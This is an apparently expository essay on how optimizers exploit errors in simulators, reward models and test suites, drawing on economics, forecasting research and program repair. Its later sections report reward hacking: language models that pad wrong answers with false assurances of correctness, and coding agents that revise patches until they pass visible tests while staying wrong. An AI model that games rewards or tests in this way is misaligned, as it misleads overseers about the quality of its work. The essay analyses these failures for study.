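Economic and social simulators have their own versions of mass balance. One person's spending is another person's income, the employed and the unemployed add up to the labour force, and a government's spending equals its taxes plus its borrowing. Forecasts have a similar rule, that the probabilities of an event happening and not happening must add up to one. But a policy works by changing people's behaviour, and these rules hold however people behave, so a simulator can satisfy them all and still get a policy's effects wrong.

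Income tax is an example. A standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, use as a benchmark, sets the tax rate on the next dollar of income at

(1 − G) / (1 − G + a·e).

G is the value society places on extra money for people above that income, and a measures how quickly the number of people falls as income rises. The elasticity, e, is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep after tax rises by one percent. With G = 0 and a = 1.5, an elasticity of 0.25 gives a tax rate of 73 percent, and an elasticity of 1 gives 40 percent. The government's books balance at either rate, so a planner cannot use an accounting check to determine which elasticity is right.

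Forecasts can likewise obey the laws of probability and still be wrong about the effects of a decision. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 percent chance that the central bank cuts interest rates and a 30 percent chance of a recession. The chance of a recession could be 10 percent after a cut and 50 percent without one, or the reverse. Both pairs average to 30 percent, so both obey the laws of probability, but a central bank trying to avoid a recession would cut rates if it believed the first pair and not if it believed the second.

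### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship estimated from past data reflects how people behaved under past policies, and that it may change when the policy does. One of his examples was the relation between inflation and unemployment.

The following version uses invented numbers. For 25 years, inflation has varied around 2 percent a year and people have expected 2 percent. When prices rise faster than people expected, wages agreed in advance become cheap for employers, who then hire more. Unemployment u therefore depends on inflation π and expected inflation πᵉ, all in percent:

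u = 6 − (π − πᵉ).

With expected inflation at 2 percent, the past data follow u = 8 − π, and a simulator fitted to them learns exactly this relation. The central bank chooses the inflation rate to minimize u² + π².

| Inflation chosen | Predicted unemployment | Predicted loss | Unemployment once expectations adjust | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 64 | 6 | 36 |
| 2 | 6 | 40 | 6 | 40 |
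| 4 | 4 | 32 | 6 | 52 |

The simulator ranks the three policies in exactly the wrong order. It ranks 4 percent inflation first, and according to the fitted relation that is also the best of all possible rates. In a labour force of 10 million, it predicts 9.6 million employed and 0.4 million unemployed, when the true numbers will be 9.4 and 0.6 million. Both pairs add up to 10 million, so checking the total would not reveal the error. A check for unfamiliar inflation rates might not help either, because inflation may well have reached 4 percent in some past years, and only a permanent rate of 4 percent is new.

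This differs from the optimizer's curse, which requires estimates whose errors vary. Here the simulator fits every past observation perfectly, and the error arises only because the bank acts on it. Even a one-year trial would confirm the prediction, because people would still expect 2 percent inflation and unemployment would fall to 4 percent.

Refitting the simulator makes the outcome worse. Once people expect 4 percent inflation, the relation becomes u = 10 − π, and the bank's best choice is 5 percent. Once they expect 5 percent, its best choice is 5.5 percent. Repeated refitting approaches 6 percent inflation with 6 percent unemployment, a loss of 72, twice the loss at zero inflation. By contrast, on Wall, the robot task with faulty position labels, correcting the data solved most of the problem because the walls did not react to the planner.

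Lucas proposed modelling the decisions behind the relation, including how people form expectations. An optimizer using a simulator with the equation above and a correct rule for πᵉ would choose zero inflation. But the rule for πᵉ is another assumption about behaviour, and accounting identities cannot confirm it.

### Coherent forecasts and accurate forecasts

Language models that forecast events offer a more direct test of what consistency checks detect. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They used 242 questions from prediction websites and 1,000 generated from news articles, all with known answers. They derived sets of logically related questions from these for ten checks, and asked the forecaster each question separately.

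They measured a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If the forecaster gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, this profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The first measure is zero when p + q = 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues used as their tolerance. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also sum to 0.1 away from 1, but they give 0.057 because an error of the same size matters more near 0 or 1. A second measure is the number of standard deviations between the forecasts and those of an ideal forecaster who simulates the future many times and counts the outcomes.

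The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The table gives the correlation across forecasters between this score and the size of the violations. Each cell lists the correlation for guaranteed profit first and for standard deviations second.

| Check | Rule | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
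| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92, 0.87 | 0.71, 0.69 |
| Chained conditional | the same for three events | 0.78, 0.71 | 0.75, 0.69 |
| And | P(A and B) is within the limits implied by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68, 0.72 | 0.54, 0.71 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.21, 0.30 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60, 0.67 | −0.36, −0.13 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the weighted average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B) | 0.20, 0.77 | −0.11, 0.06 |
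| Or | P(A or B) is within the limits implied by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14, 0.24 | −0.24, −0.31 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62, 0.85 | 0.49, 0.66 |

The conditional check exceeds 0.9 in only one of its four measurements but is informative in all four. The negation check points the wrong way on news questions. One likely reason is that some checks are easy to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster that answers 50 percent to every question satisfies the negation and expected-evidence checks perfectly but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

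Large violations are therefore a useful warning long before anyone knows the outcomes. The combined consistency scores tracked accuracy better than the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam, which had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score on the two sets of questions. Paleka and colleagues point out that the relation arises partly because better models are better at both tasks, and they tested only a limited range of forecasters. The correlations also compare whole forecasters with one another, whereas a filter has to tell good predictions from bad ones within a single simulator.

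In their other experiment, Paleka and colleagues changed the forecasts so that they would pass the checks. Their method, ArbitrageForecaster, takes a model's forecasts for a set of related questions and replaces them with the coherent probabilities that a trader would use to extract the largest guaranteed profit. They applied it to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, using the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks, and repeated the correction up to four times. The paraphrase check requires the same forecast for two wordings of a question. Violations of the chosen checks fell, especially for negation, and a version that used negation and paraphrase together improved on both. But they found no reliable improvement in accuracy or on checks not used in the correction.

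For example, suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and the forecaster gives 0.5 for the event and 0.6 for its opposite. The errors are −0.2 and +0.3. Each has a visible part of +0.05, and the invisible parts are −0.25 and +0.25. The correction removes the visible part, giving forecasts of 0.45 and 0.55, which add up to one. Both are now off by 0.25, so the forecast for the event is slightly worse than before.

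This supports the part of the claim about what remains after filtering. Once a procedure adjusts predictions to pass a check, passing it is no longer evidence of accuracy. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on consistency could likewise learn to score well without becoming more accurate. The experiment doesn't test concentration, though, because ArbitrageForecaster never searched for plans with high predicted rewards. It also covered only a few combinations of checks, since each added layer of correction multiplies the number of forecasts required. Without a good model of the world, satisfying all ten checks at once would be much harder than satisfying a few.

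### Training forecasters to be consistent

Later work has combined consistency with accuracy, but the accuracy seems to come from something other than consistency. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) started with forecasts from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that could search the news. For each question they generated about six related ones, such as its opposite or a stricter version of the same event. They then trained a smaller language model to revise each group of forecasts after reading all of them and the reasoning behind them. The training rewarded accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts.

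The table compares this model with several alternatives on 1,587 test questions. Sum violations are probabilities that don't add up to one, and order violations are cases where a stricter event gets a higher probability than a looser one. Negative numbers are improvements on the original forecasts.

| Method | Sum violations | Order violations | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest correction that satisfies every constraint | −100% | −100% | −2.8% |
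| GPT-5.1, instructed to reconcile the forecasts | −100% | −100% | +4.0% |
| Average of ten runs of the original forecaster | −42% | −53% | −6.6% |
| Trained model | −86% | −83% | −9.3% |
| Trained model without the consistency objective | −52% | −37% | −9.7% |
| Trained model without access to the reasoning | −82% | −79% | −2.7% |

One of the two perfectly consistent methods is more accurate than the original forecaster, and the other is less accurate. The smallest correction can't reduce accuracy on average across a whole group of questions, because the true probabilities satisfy the constraints, and moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set never increases their total squared distance from the true probabilities. But the correction helps only a little. The trained model's results show that at least 9.3 percent of the Brier score was avoidable, and removing every violation left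 about 70 percent of that avoidable loss.

Dropping the consistency objective did not significantly change accuracy. Withholding the reasoning reduced the gain to about that of the mechanical correction, even though most violations still disappeared. The related questions mattered little for accuracy, since a version trained instead on ten separate forecasts of the same question, each with its reasoning, still improved the Brier score by 8.9 percent. Most of the gain therefore depended on the reasoning, which contains evidence about the event itself and can reveal errors that violate no law of probability.

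*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase a reward, had mixed effects on a small forecaster's consistency. On Paleka and colleagues' long-term questions, violations fell by 15 percent overall by the guaranteed-profit measure, and by 75 percent on the "and" check, but forecasts for events and their opposites became less consistent.

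The number of rules checked also affects how much inconsistency appears. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured inconsistency in forecasts about stock returns as the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting on many related events at once. Inconsistency increased when the events had richer logical relationships, and adding irrelevant details to the questions could increase it tenfold. A forecaster that passes a few simple checks may therefore still make many errors that a fuller set would catch.

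None of these experiments used the forecasts to choose a policy. An optimizer could have a forecaster estimate the chance of meeting a goal under each of a thousand policies, discard the incoherent answers and keep the policy with the highest probability. Testing whether this search finds errors that the coherence checks miss would require carrying out the chosen policies, or running the search on past decisions with known results.

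### Optimizers that train on simulated people

Companies have optimized against simulated people and then tested the results on real ones. In *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) used about 400 million records to build a simulator of customers on Taobao, a large Chinese shopping website. A simulated customer sees a page of products and then buys something, turns the page or leaves. The optimizer controls how the search engine ranks products, and it earns a reward for each purchase.

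Shi and colleagues observed that a powerful optimizer could do well with simulated customers and poorly with real ones. A structural check would have rejected nothing, because every simulated customer did one of the three permitted things. Each ranking decision was a list of numbers, and they reduced the reward for decisions whose numbers were larger overall than those of most past decisions. In live tests, the optimizer with this penalty always led to more sales than the one without it. Like clipping a robot's actions, the penalty keeps the search near plans for which the simulator has data.

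The simulator was still useful despite its exploitable errors. On the real website, customers made a purchase on 10.1 percent of the pages ranked by the simulator-trained policy, compared with 9.6 and 9.8 percent for two policies that learned directly from past data. Shi and colleagues had collected their data while the search engine ranked products at random, so the simulator could learn how customers respond to many different rankings. They also noted that a change in the platform's strategy changes the environment in which customers act, which is a form of the Lucas problem.

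A more recent experiment isolates the effect of the simulator. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of the same small AI assistant on conversations with different simulated users. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. Another was the same model after training on real people's messages to chatbots. The same two language models judged the conversations and supplied the reward in both cases. The scores below run from 0 to 100. Afterward, 283 people compared pairs of assistants on writing tasks.

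| Assistant | Score with role-playing user | Score with user fitted to human data | Share of comparisons won against the original, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | |
| Trained on role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained on fitted user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training on the role-playing user raised the assistant's score by 20 points but produced no detectable benefit for people (the 95 percent interval for the win rate is 46.5 to 54.9). The role-playing user gave almost the same score to the other trained assistant, which people did prefer, so its scores did not distinguish a useful improvement from a useless one. Flaws in the judges can't explain the difference between the two assistants, because the same judges evaluated both.

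The fitted user was better, but its scores were still too high. It gave the assistant trained on role-playing a gain of 12 points, though people showed no clear preference for that assistant. The comparison is rough, since scores and preferences use different scales and the human test covered only writing. It also doesn't prove that the assistant had found specific errors to exploit. The assistant may have learned to handle the polite, orderly messages that the simulator produced without learning anything that helped with real ones.

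The assistant did not improve significantly when a stronger language model role-played the user, but it did when the fitted user was a larger model. On a separate benchmark of real requests, the choice between role-played and fitted users mattered most for creative writing and made no significant difference for mathematics and coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on mathematics and coding tasks depends mostly on finding the correct answer and much less on how the user behaves.

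Some of the excess optimism exists before any optimization. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent, and compared them with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start and rarely objected to mistakes. The agent succeeded more often with simulated users than with people. On an index of how closely users resemble humans, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7.

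An optimizer can add to this bias by finding whatever pleases the simulated user. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes simulated users who agree with an assistant's mistakes, which training can reinforce. These conversations obey almost no structural constraints, so structural checks miss nearly all the error from the start. The experiments show that optimizing against simulated people can fail, but for this reason they can't show whether a filter concentrates the errors.

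### Sharing money in a laboratory

Economic games come closer to a test, because they have an exact budget and real players. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), four players receive coins each round and choose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 percent, and a rule divides it among the players. The researchers used reinforcement learning to find a rule that players would vote for.

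This search ran in two simulators. In one, neural networks imitated how people had played. In the other, the players were rational, meaning they learned to maximize their own earnings. The rule divides the same kind of fund in both, so an accounting check gives the same result for each.

The difference mattered when one player received more coins than the other three. The rule optimized for rational players paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who held a majority of the votes. When real people played under it, the rich player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. Overall, 57.2 percent of people preferred the rule optimized on imitated players. When all players received equal amounts, the two rules were about equally popular, so the rational simulator's error mattered in only some of the situations the planner faced.

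The best counterexample to the claim is a later experiment by some of the same researchers, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024). It used a game in which a planner hands out money from a shared pool and each player decides how much to return. The pool grows if players return enough and can run out if they don't. The researchers again trained neural networks to imitate people, then trained a planner to maximize how much money the simulated players kept over the whole game.

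With 40 new groups of people, the planner produced a surplus about 150 percent greater than the best of three simple rules did. Simulations with model players had closely predicted the outcomes, including the surplus, the inequality and how long the pool lasted. The planner had searched for its plan in a learned model of human behaviour, and the plan it chose also worked with real people.

The training data help explain this. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues recorded several hundred games under many different rules, from equal shares to shares proportional to past contributions, so the networks could learn how behaviour depends on the rule. The inflation simulator had no comparable variation in expectations to learn from. The game was also small, with four players each choosing one number per round.

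They then checked whether the result held once people got used to the planner, using a second planner trained on additional data that included games under the first. Groups played three games in a row under it, and their surplus rose from the first game to the third, while it fell under a rule that gave shares in proportion to contributions. People adapted to the policy in a way that helped it. Some of the simulator's predictions remain untested, such as an average of 271 rounds before the pool ran dry, because the real games in that experiment stopped after 40.

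### Societies of language models

Karten and colleagues optimized income tax in a much richer simulated society. Up to 100 workers, each a language model with a written biography, decide how many hours to work. Another language model proposes tax rates and receives the resulting social welfare as its reward. The simulator returns all tax revenue to the workers in equal shares, so the budget balances exactly. It draws the workers' skills from a distribution fitted to US census data.

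In the simulation, the chosen taxes raised social welfare 93 percent above its level under current US rates. Neither the balanced budget nor the census data tests the part of the simulator that produced this gain. The census shows what people earn under existing taxes, but the gain depends on how they would respond to other taxes and how satisfied they would feel. In this version of the simulator, a language model judges whether each worker is satisfied with the tax, and a dissatisfied worker can lose half of the year's utility, the measure of wellbeing used to calculate social welfare. Moving workers from dissatisfied to satisfied could therefore account for much of the gain.

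Karten and colleagues also let the simulated workers vote on who sets the taxes. They say this mitigates the Lucas critique because the rules can evolve with the economy. But Lucas asked how people respond when the rules change, and in this simulation the responses still come from language models playing workers.

They tested the taxes only on simulated workers. *TaxAgent* (2025) likewise evaluates a language-model tax planner in a simulated economy. *PolicySim* (2026) trains simulated users to match data from social platforms, then optimizes the platform's interventions on them. The training makes the users' ordinary behaviour more realistic, but their response to new interventions still has to be tested. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues recruited nearly 5,000 people for their games, so a laboratory tax experiment is feasible. It could compare the welfare predicted by the simulation with what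 real players earn, for taxes chosen by a search and taxes chosen at random.

### Planning for errors that past data could not reveal

Testing a policy on people is not always possible, and a central bank can't try out an inflation target on a separate country. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a method for such cases, robust control, which they set out in their book *Robustness* (2008). The planner treats the fitted model p as an approximation and chooses the plan that does best against a harmful alternative q:

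maximize over plans the minimum over q of [expected reward under q + θ·D(q, p)].

D is the relative entropy, which measures how easily data can distinguish q from p. The penalty θ·D keeps the planner from guarding against alternatives that are very different from the fitted model. A smaller θ makes the planner more cautious. If the model predicts a normally distributed reward with mean m and variance s², the worst case is worth m − s²/(2θ), so the planner gives a lower value to plans with uncertain outcomes. If a simulator is wrong but predicts a small s², this deduction is small and gives the planner little protection.

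Hansen and Sargent choose θ using a detection-error probability, which is the chance that a statistical test, given as much data as the planner has, picks the wrong one of the two models. It is 50 percent when the models are indistinguishable and close to zero when the data easily separate them. A planner might guard against alternatives for which this probability is at least 10 percent, since past data could not reliably have ruled them out.

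A simplified version for the inflation example considers only errors in the slope of the fitted relation. Suppose unemployment also varies randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and past inflation varied around 2 percent with the same standard deviation. If the true slope differs from the fitted one by d, the detection-error probability after 25 years of data is Φ(−5d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 10 percent at d = 0.51, so the bank plans for an extra point of inflation to reduce unemployment by anywhere from 0.49 to 1.51 points. To do as well as possible in the worst case in that range, it chooses 2.8 percent inflation instead of 4. Once expectations adjust, the loss is 44 instead of 52. These figures leave out the random variation, which adds the same amount to every plan.

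The range excludes zero, the slope that the bank will face in the long run. A slope of zero has a detection-error probability of only 0.6 percent, because inflation clearly did affect unemployment in the past. The alternative that matters is a model in which inflation reduces unemployment only until people come to expect it. That model matches the fitted relation on every past observation, so its detection-error probability is 50 percent.

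A bank that planned for both models would choose 2 percent inflation, where the models make the same prediction and the loss is 40. If the fitted relation were permanent, the bank would have done better at 4 percent, where the loss is 32. To protect itself, the bank must consider that expectations might change, although nothing in its data or accounts suggests this. A bank that considered only errors in the slope would still choose 2.8 percent.

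## How far does the comparison with reward hacking carry?

Reward hacking occurs when an optimizer earns a high reward without achieving what people wanted the reward to measure. This can happen even with a perfect forecast, because the goal is wrong, as when a planner told to minimize reported infections closes the test centres. The central bank in the inflation example had the right goal but a wrong forecast. Many experiments on reward hacking include a check that the optimizer has to satisfy, so they may help predict what a filtered search does in a simulator if the two problems are similar enough.

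### Reversed rankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives the two problems parallel definitions. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation, and its value is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. A simulator is exploitable if some policy is worth more than another in reality but less in the simulator. A substitute reward is hackable if, with the simulator fixed, some policy is worth more than another under the true reward but less under the substitute, a definition that Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022. The simulator reversed plans A and C for the city, since A leads to 3,000 fewer infections than C but the simulator predicts 4,500 more. This meaning of "exploitable" is narrower than the one used so far, because it excludes errors that raise the value of every policy equally and so leave their ranking unchanged.

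By the main theorem, if a set contains some policy and all small variations of it, a simulator that doesn't rank all policies exactly as reality does must reverse at least one pair in the set. The theorem excludes the trivial case in which every policy has the same value. In the proof, any small change to a policy that raises its true value and lowers its simulated value gives a reversed pair. If no such change exists anywhere in the set, the two values rise and fall together there. Each value is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities, so this agreement extends to all policies and the simulator ranks them all correctly. The theorem still holds if the optimizer considers only policies that are close to optimal.

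The theorem still applies to simulators that satisfy structural constraints. If every state in a simulator contains exactly 100,000 people, a headcount accepts both policies in any pair the simulator reverses. Filtering policies with a tolerance doesn't avoid the theorem either. A small enough change to an accepted policy barely changes the predicted total, so the accepted policies normally include a set of the kind the theorem requires.

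But the theorem shows only that exploits exist. This supports the premise that a filtered search has something left to exploit, but gives no reason to expect the search to favor either visible or invisible errors when both are available. The pair of policies whose ranking is reversed may not include the one an optimizer would choose, and the difference between them may be a hundredth of an infection. The theorem also doesn't cover a search through a fixed list of plans.

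A second result limits the size of the reversals. Let δ be the largest difference, over all situations and actions, between the probabilities that the simulator and reality assign to what happens next. Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and let h be the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that count. Then no two policies can differ by more than ε in reality and by more than ε the other way in the simulator, provided that h is at most

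H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

For ε = 1 (one step's worth of reward), this simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. A simulator with δ = 0.01 is safe in this sense for 11 steps. A horizon of 101 steps requires δ = 0.0001, so planning about ten times as far requires a simulator a hundred times as accurate.

A simple example reaches this limit. One state gives a reward of 1 per step, and another gives no reward and has no exit. In reality, the first action always stays in the rewarding state and the second leaves it with probability 0.01, but the simulator swaps the two actions. With h = 11, always choosing the first action is worth 11 in reality and always choosing the second is worth 10, while the simulator reverses these values. The probabilities add up to one in both versions, so checking that they do can't reveal which is right. A test on ordinary plans can't establish δ either, because δ is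 the largest error anywhere.

The paper also proves that every case of model exploitation yields a case of reward hacking. Given a reversed pair, the proof defines a new reward that scores each action in each situation by how much more often the policy that is worse in reality takes it there than the other policy does. Under the real dynamics, this reward ranks the worse policy first. The converse is false. If the true reward counts only days without closures and the substitute counts days with them, the two rank policies in opposite order, but no error about the epidemic can reverse the ranking because the reward doesn't depend on the epidemic.

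A reward hack therefore needn't have a counterpart in any simulator. Also, nobody would write the reward used in the proof, so we can't use the theorem to infer how often simulators fail from how often rewards do. Experiments on reward hacking are evidence about simulators only where the mechanism is the same.

### Judges that share an error

The closest match comes from reward models, neural networks that learn from people's choices between pairs of responses to predict which response people would prefer. Developers use them to train language models, which can learn to write responses that the reward model overrates. A common defence is to use several reward models, because a response that exploits an error in one may score badly with the others. Their disagreement can expose an error even when nobody knows how good the response really is, much as a wrong headcount can expose an error in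 a simulator.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles of five reward models that differed from the start of their training. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary data but often gave different scores to responses that a search had selected. When the researchers generated many summaries of a text and kept the one with the highest average score, a larger reward model scored it above an ordinary summary 90 percent of the time, compared with 85.3 percent when a single model did the scoring.

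Reinforcement learning then exposed errors that all five members shared. In the human preference data, about 8 percent of an assistant's responses used a list format, among both preferred and rejected responses. Training against the ensemble raised this to about 50 percent, as did training against each of three members alone. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the source text, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles capture uncertainty about close calls, but their members can all extrapolate in the same wrong way far from their training data.

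This resembles the model with two kinds of error. The ensemble lowered the total error, but a shared error involving lists stayed about as large as before. The experiment doesn't establish that the remaining overstatement was concentrated in shared errors, because nobody measured how much of it came from them.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the mathematics. Suppose m judges score a response, and each score is the true quality plus an error with variance σ². If the errors have an average correlation of ρ, the error of the average score has variance

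σ² (1/m + ρ(m − 1)/m),

and the expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores around their average, is σ²(1 − ρ)(m − 1)/m. The two always add up to σ². The table gives the results for five judges with σ² = 1. Its last column assumes normal errors and 10,000 equally good responses, for which the winner's overstatement with a single judge would be 3.85.

| Correlation between judges | Variance of the average's error | Expected disagreement | Overstatement of the winner |
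|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 3.7 |

As the judges' errors become more alike, the judges disagree less and their average score becomes less reliable. Someone who took low disagreement as a sign of safety would therefore put the most trust in the panel with the least reliable average.

Disagreement measures only the part of the error that is orthogonal to the average, so it misses errors that shift all the scores the same way. The headcount instead misses errors that cancel out.

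Disagreement therefore adds little once a search already uses the judges' average score. The errors on which judges differ cancel in the average, so they can't raise it. This is the earlier case where only invisible errors affect the reward. If the errors are normally distributed and equally correlated, rejecting responses with high disagreement reduces overstatement only by leaving fewer candidates. The experiments fit this. Eisenstein and colleagues found that penalizing disagreement usually did no better than plain averaging, and Afrin and Shihab tried five alternatives to the plain average, none of which clearly selected better responses. Disagreement is more useful if the search maximizes one judge's score and the other four serve as a check. By the earlier square-root rule, a strict filter would then leave 45 percent of the overstatement if the correlation between judges' errors is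 0, and 77 percent if it is 0.5.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If five judges all give a response 8 points, its true quality may be 8, or it may be 5 with every judge scoring it 3 points too high. The scores and the disagreement between judges are identical in both cases.

They can still bound what a search gains from such errors. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected overstatement of the best of K candidates is at most √(2v log K), plus any constant offset in the judges' scores. Here v is the variance of the average's error, or a somewhat larger number if the errors aren't normal. For v = 0.6 and K = 10,000, the bound is 3.3, close to the 3.0 in the table. The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates, as the winner's overstatement does in the earlier model.

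In a test on school mathematics problems, five real judges ranked 32 answers to each problem, all from a small language model. At least one of the 32 answers was correct on 37 percent of the problems. Selecting by the judges' average score gave a correct answer on 10 percent, compared with about 7 percent for a typical single judge, and reduced overstatement. In a separate test, four judges provided about as much information as 1.5 independent judges would have.

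The bound doesn't cover a model that keeps changing in response to its evaluators. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a language model on similar problems and rewarded it according to an evaluator's confidence that the answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, as the model padded wrong solutions with empty assurances that they were right. Averaging four evaluators smoothed the reward but did not prevent the late collapse. One of the four was the model in training, so the panel was not fully independent.

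Giving the evaluator the true answer on only 1 percent of the problems prevented most of the collapse. This agrees with the proof that detecting a shared error requires evidence from outside the panel. For the city, records from a few real closures might likewise be more useful than four more simulators trained on the same data.

### Patches that pass the tests

In automatic program repair, the filter is part of the search by design. A repair system tries many changes to a faulty program and keeps a patch that passes a set of tests. Researchers call such a patch plausible. It is correct only if the program also behaves correctly on inputs the tests don't cover.

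GenProg, an early program repair system, had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 defects. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) found correct GenProg patches for two of these defects. For 37 of the 55, no patch gave the right outputs on the tests. These patches had passed largely because some test scripts checked only that the program exited normally. Of the 110 patches that gave the right outputs, 104 amounted to deleting part of the program.

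They then added tests that exposed the wrong patches and ran GenProg again on those defects. It found no patches. This counts against the claim, since the stricter tests did not lead the search to subtler errors. But GenProg's search space may have contained no correct patches for these defects and few other ways to pass the tests.

Richer search spaces contain many more wrong patches that pass. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, examined two later systems on 69 defects. Patches that passed the tests typically outnumbered correct ones by a factor of hundreds to a thousand. For the programming language PHP, which had at least ten times as many tests as the other programs, the factor was only in the tens. Larger search spaces contained correct patches for more defects, but the systems often found fewer correct patches in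 them, because testing took longer and wrong patches passed first. Both systems did better than picking a passing patch at random, because they test the most promising patches first and rank them using information that the tests don't contain. One uses hand-written rules, and the other uses features it learned from successful human patches. The original search spaces contained a correct patch for 19 defects, and the first patch to pass was correct for 11 of these in one system and 15 in the other.

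One check in automated program repair closely resembles a structural constraint. A patch shouldn't make a program crash or corrupt its memory, whatever the program is for. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies, describes a tool that tests for this without needing the right output. The tool rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches (75 percent) in a fixed collection, but when its developers built it into a repair search, the search correctly repaired only one more bug. The audit doesn't report whether the search found other wrong patches instead or no patches at all.

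Studies of AI coding agents find the same kind of error on a larger scale. Many use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. When they ran all the tests written by the projects' developers, 68 patches failed. Generated tests showed that 260 behaved differently from the human-written fix. They inspected 77 of these and judged 22 wrong, 4 correct and 51 unclear. From these results, they estimate that about 11 percent of passing patches are wrong.

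*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents, about 20 percent. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. In one case, 25 patches didn't convert a password setting to text before passing it on. The original test used only passwords that were already text, so it couldn't detect the omission. A new test can also reject a valid alternative solution, so the 20 percent isn't an exact error rate. Wu and colleagues note that 53 of the 500 problems had new tests tied to details of the reference solution. Yu and colleagues revised or removed those tests before the main count.

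These audits show that wrong patches pass weak tests, but that part of the claim is true by definition. Learning whether optimization makes this worse requires comparing patches that passed at the first attempt with patches that an AI system revised until they passed. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) makes this comparison possible. Two language models wrote patches for 449 problems, received the results of generated tests, and revised the patches that failed. Hidden tests then checked the final patches. The table combines the paper's figures with counts from Wu and colleagues.

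| Patches that passed the visible tests | Failed the hidden tests (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | Failed the hidden tests (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|
| At the first attempt | 50 of 229 (22%) | 58 of 176 (33%) |
| Only after revision | 14 of 22 (64%) | 13 of 22 (59%) |
| Together | 64 of 251 (25%) | 71 of 198 (36%) |

Patches revised to satisfy the visible tests were two to three times as likely to be wrong in a way that those tests missed. This is what we would expect if optimization shifts errors to where the check can't detect them. But the revised patches also came from harder problems, on which the first attempt had failed, and some of the generated tests may have been wrong. Revision also added eight correct patches for one model and nine for the other.

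The design of *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), a study of repairs after changes to software libraries, could separate these explanations. The study counts the wrong repairs each check accepts and the correct ones it rejects, both among all possible repairs in a finite set and among those that language models produced. If a check accepts wrong repairs more often when a model produced them than when they come from the full set, the difficulty of the problem can't be the reason.

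### Attributes that the reward leaves out

A theorem about incomplete goals comes closer to predicting the direction of the errors. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a world with several attributes that people value, such as the revenue, quality and diversity of a website's recommendations. People want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. An optimizer is rewarded for only some of these attributes. If it settles on a final state, every unrewarded attribute is at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the optimizer could lower that attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one, and earn more reward.

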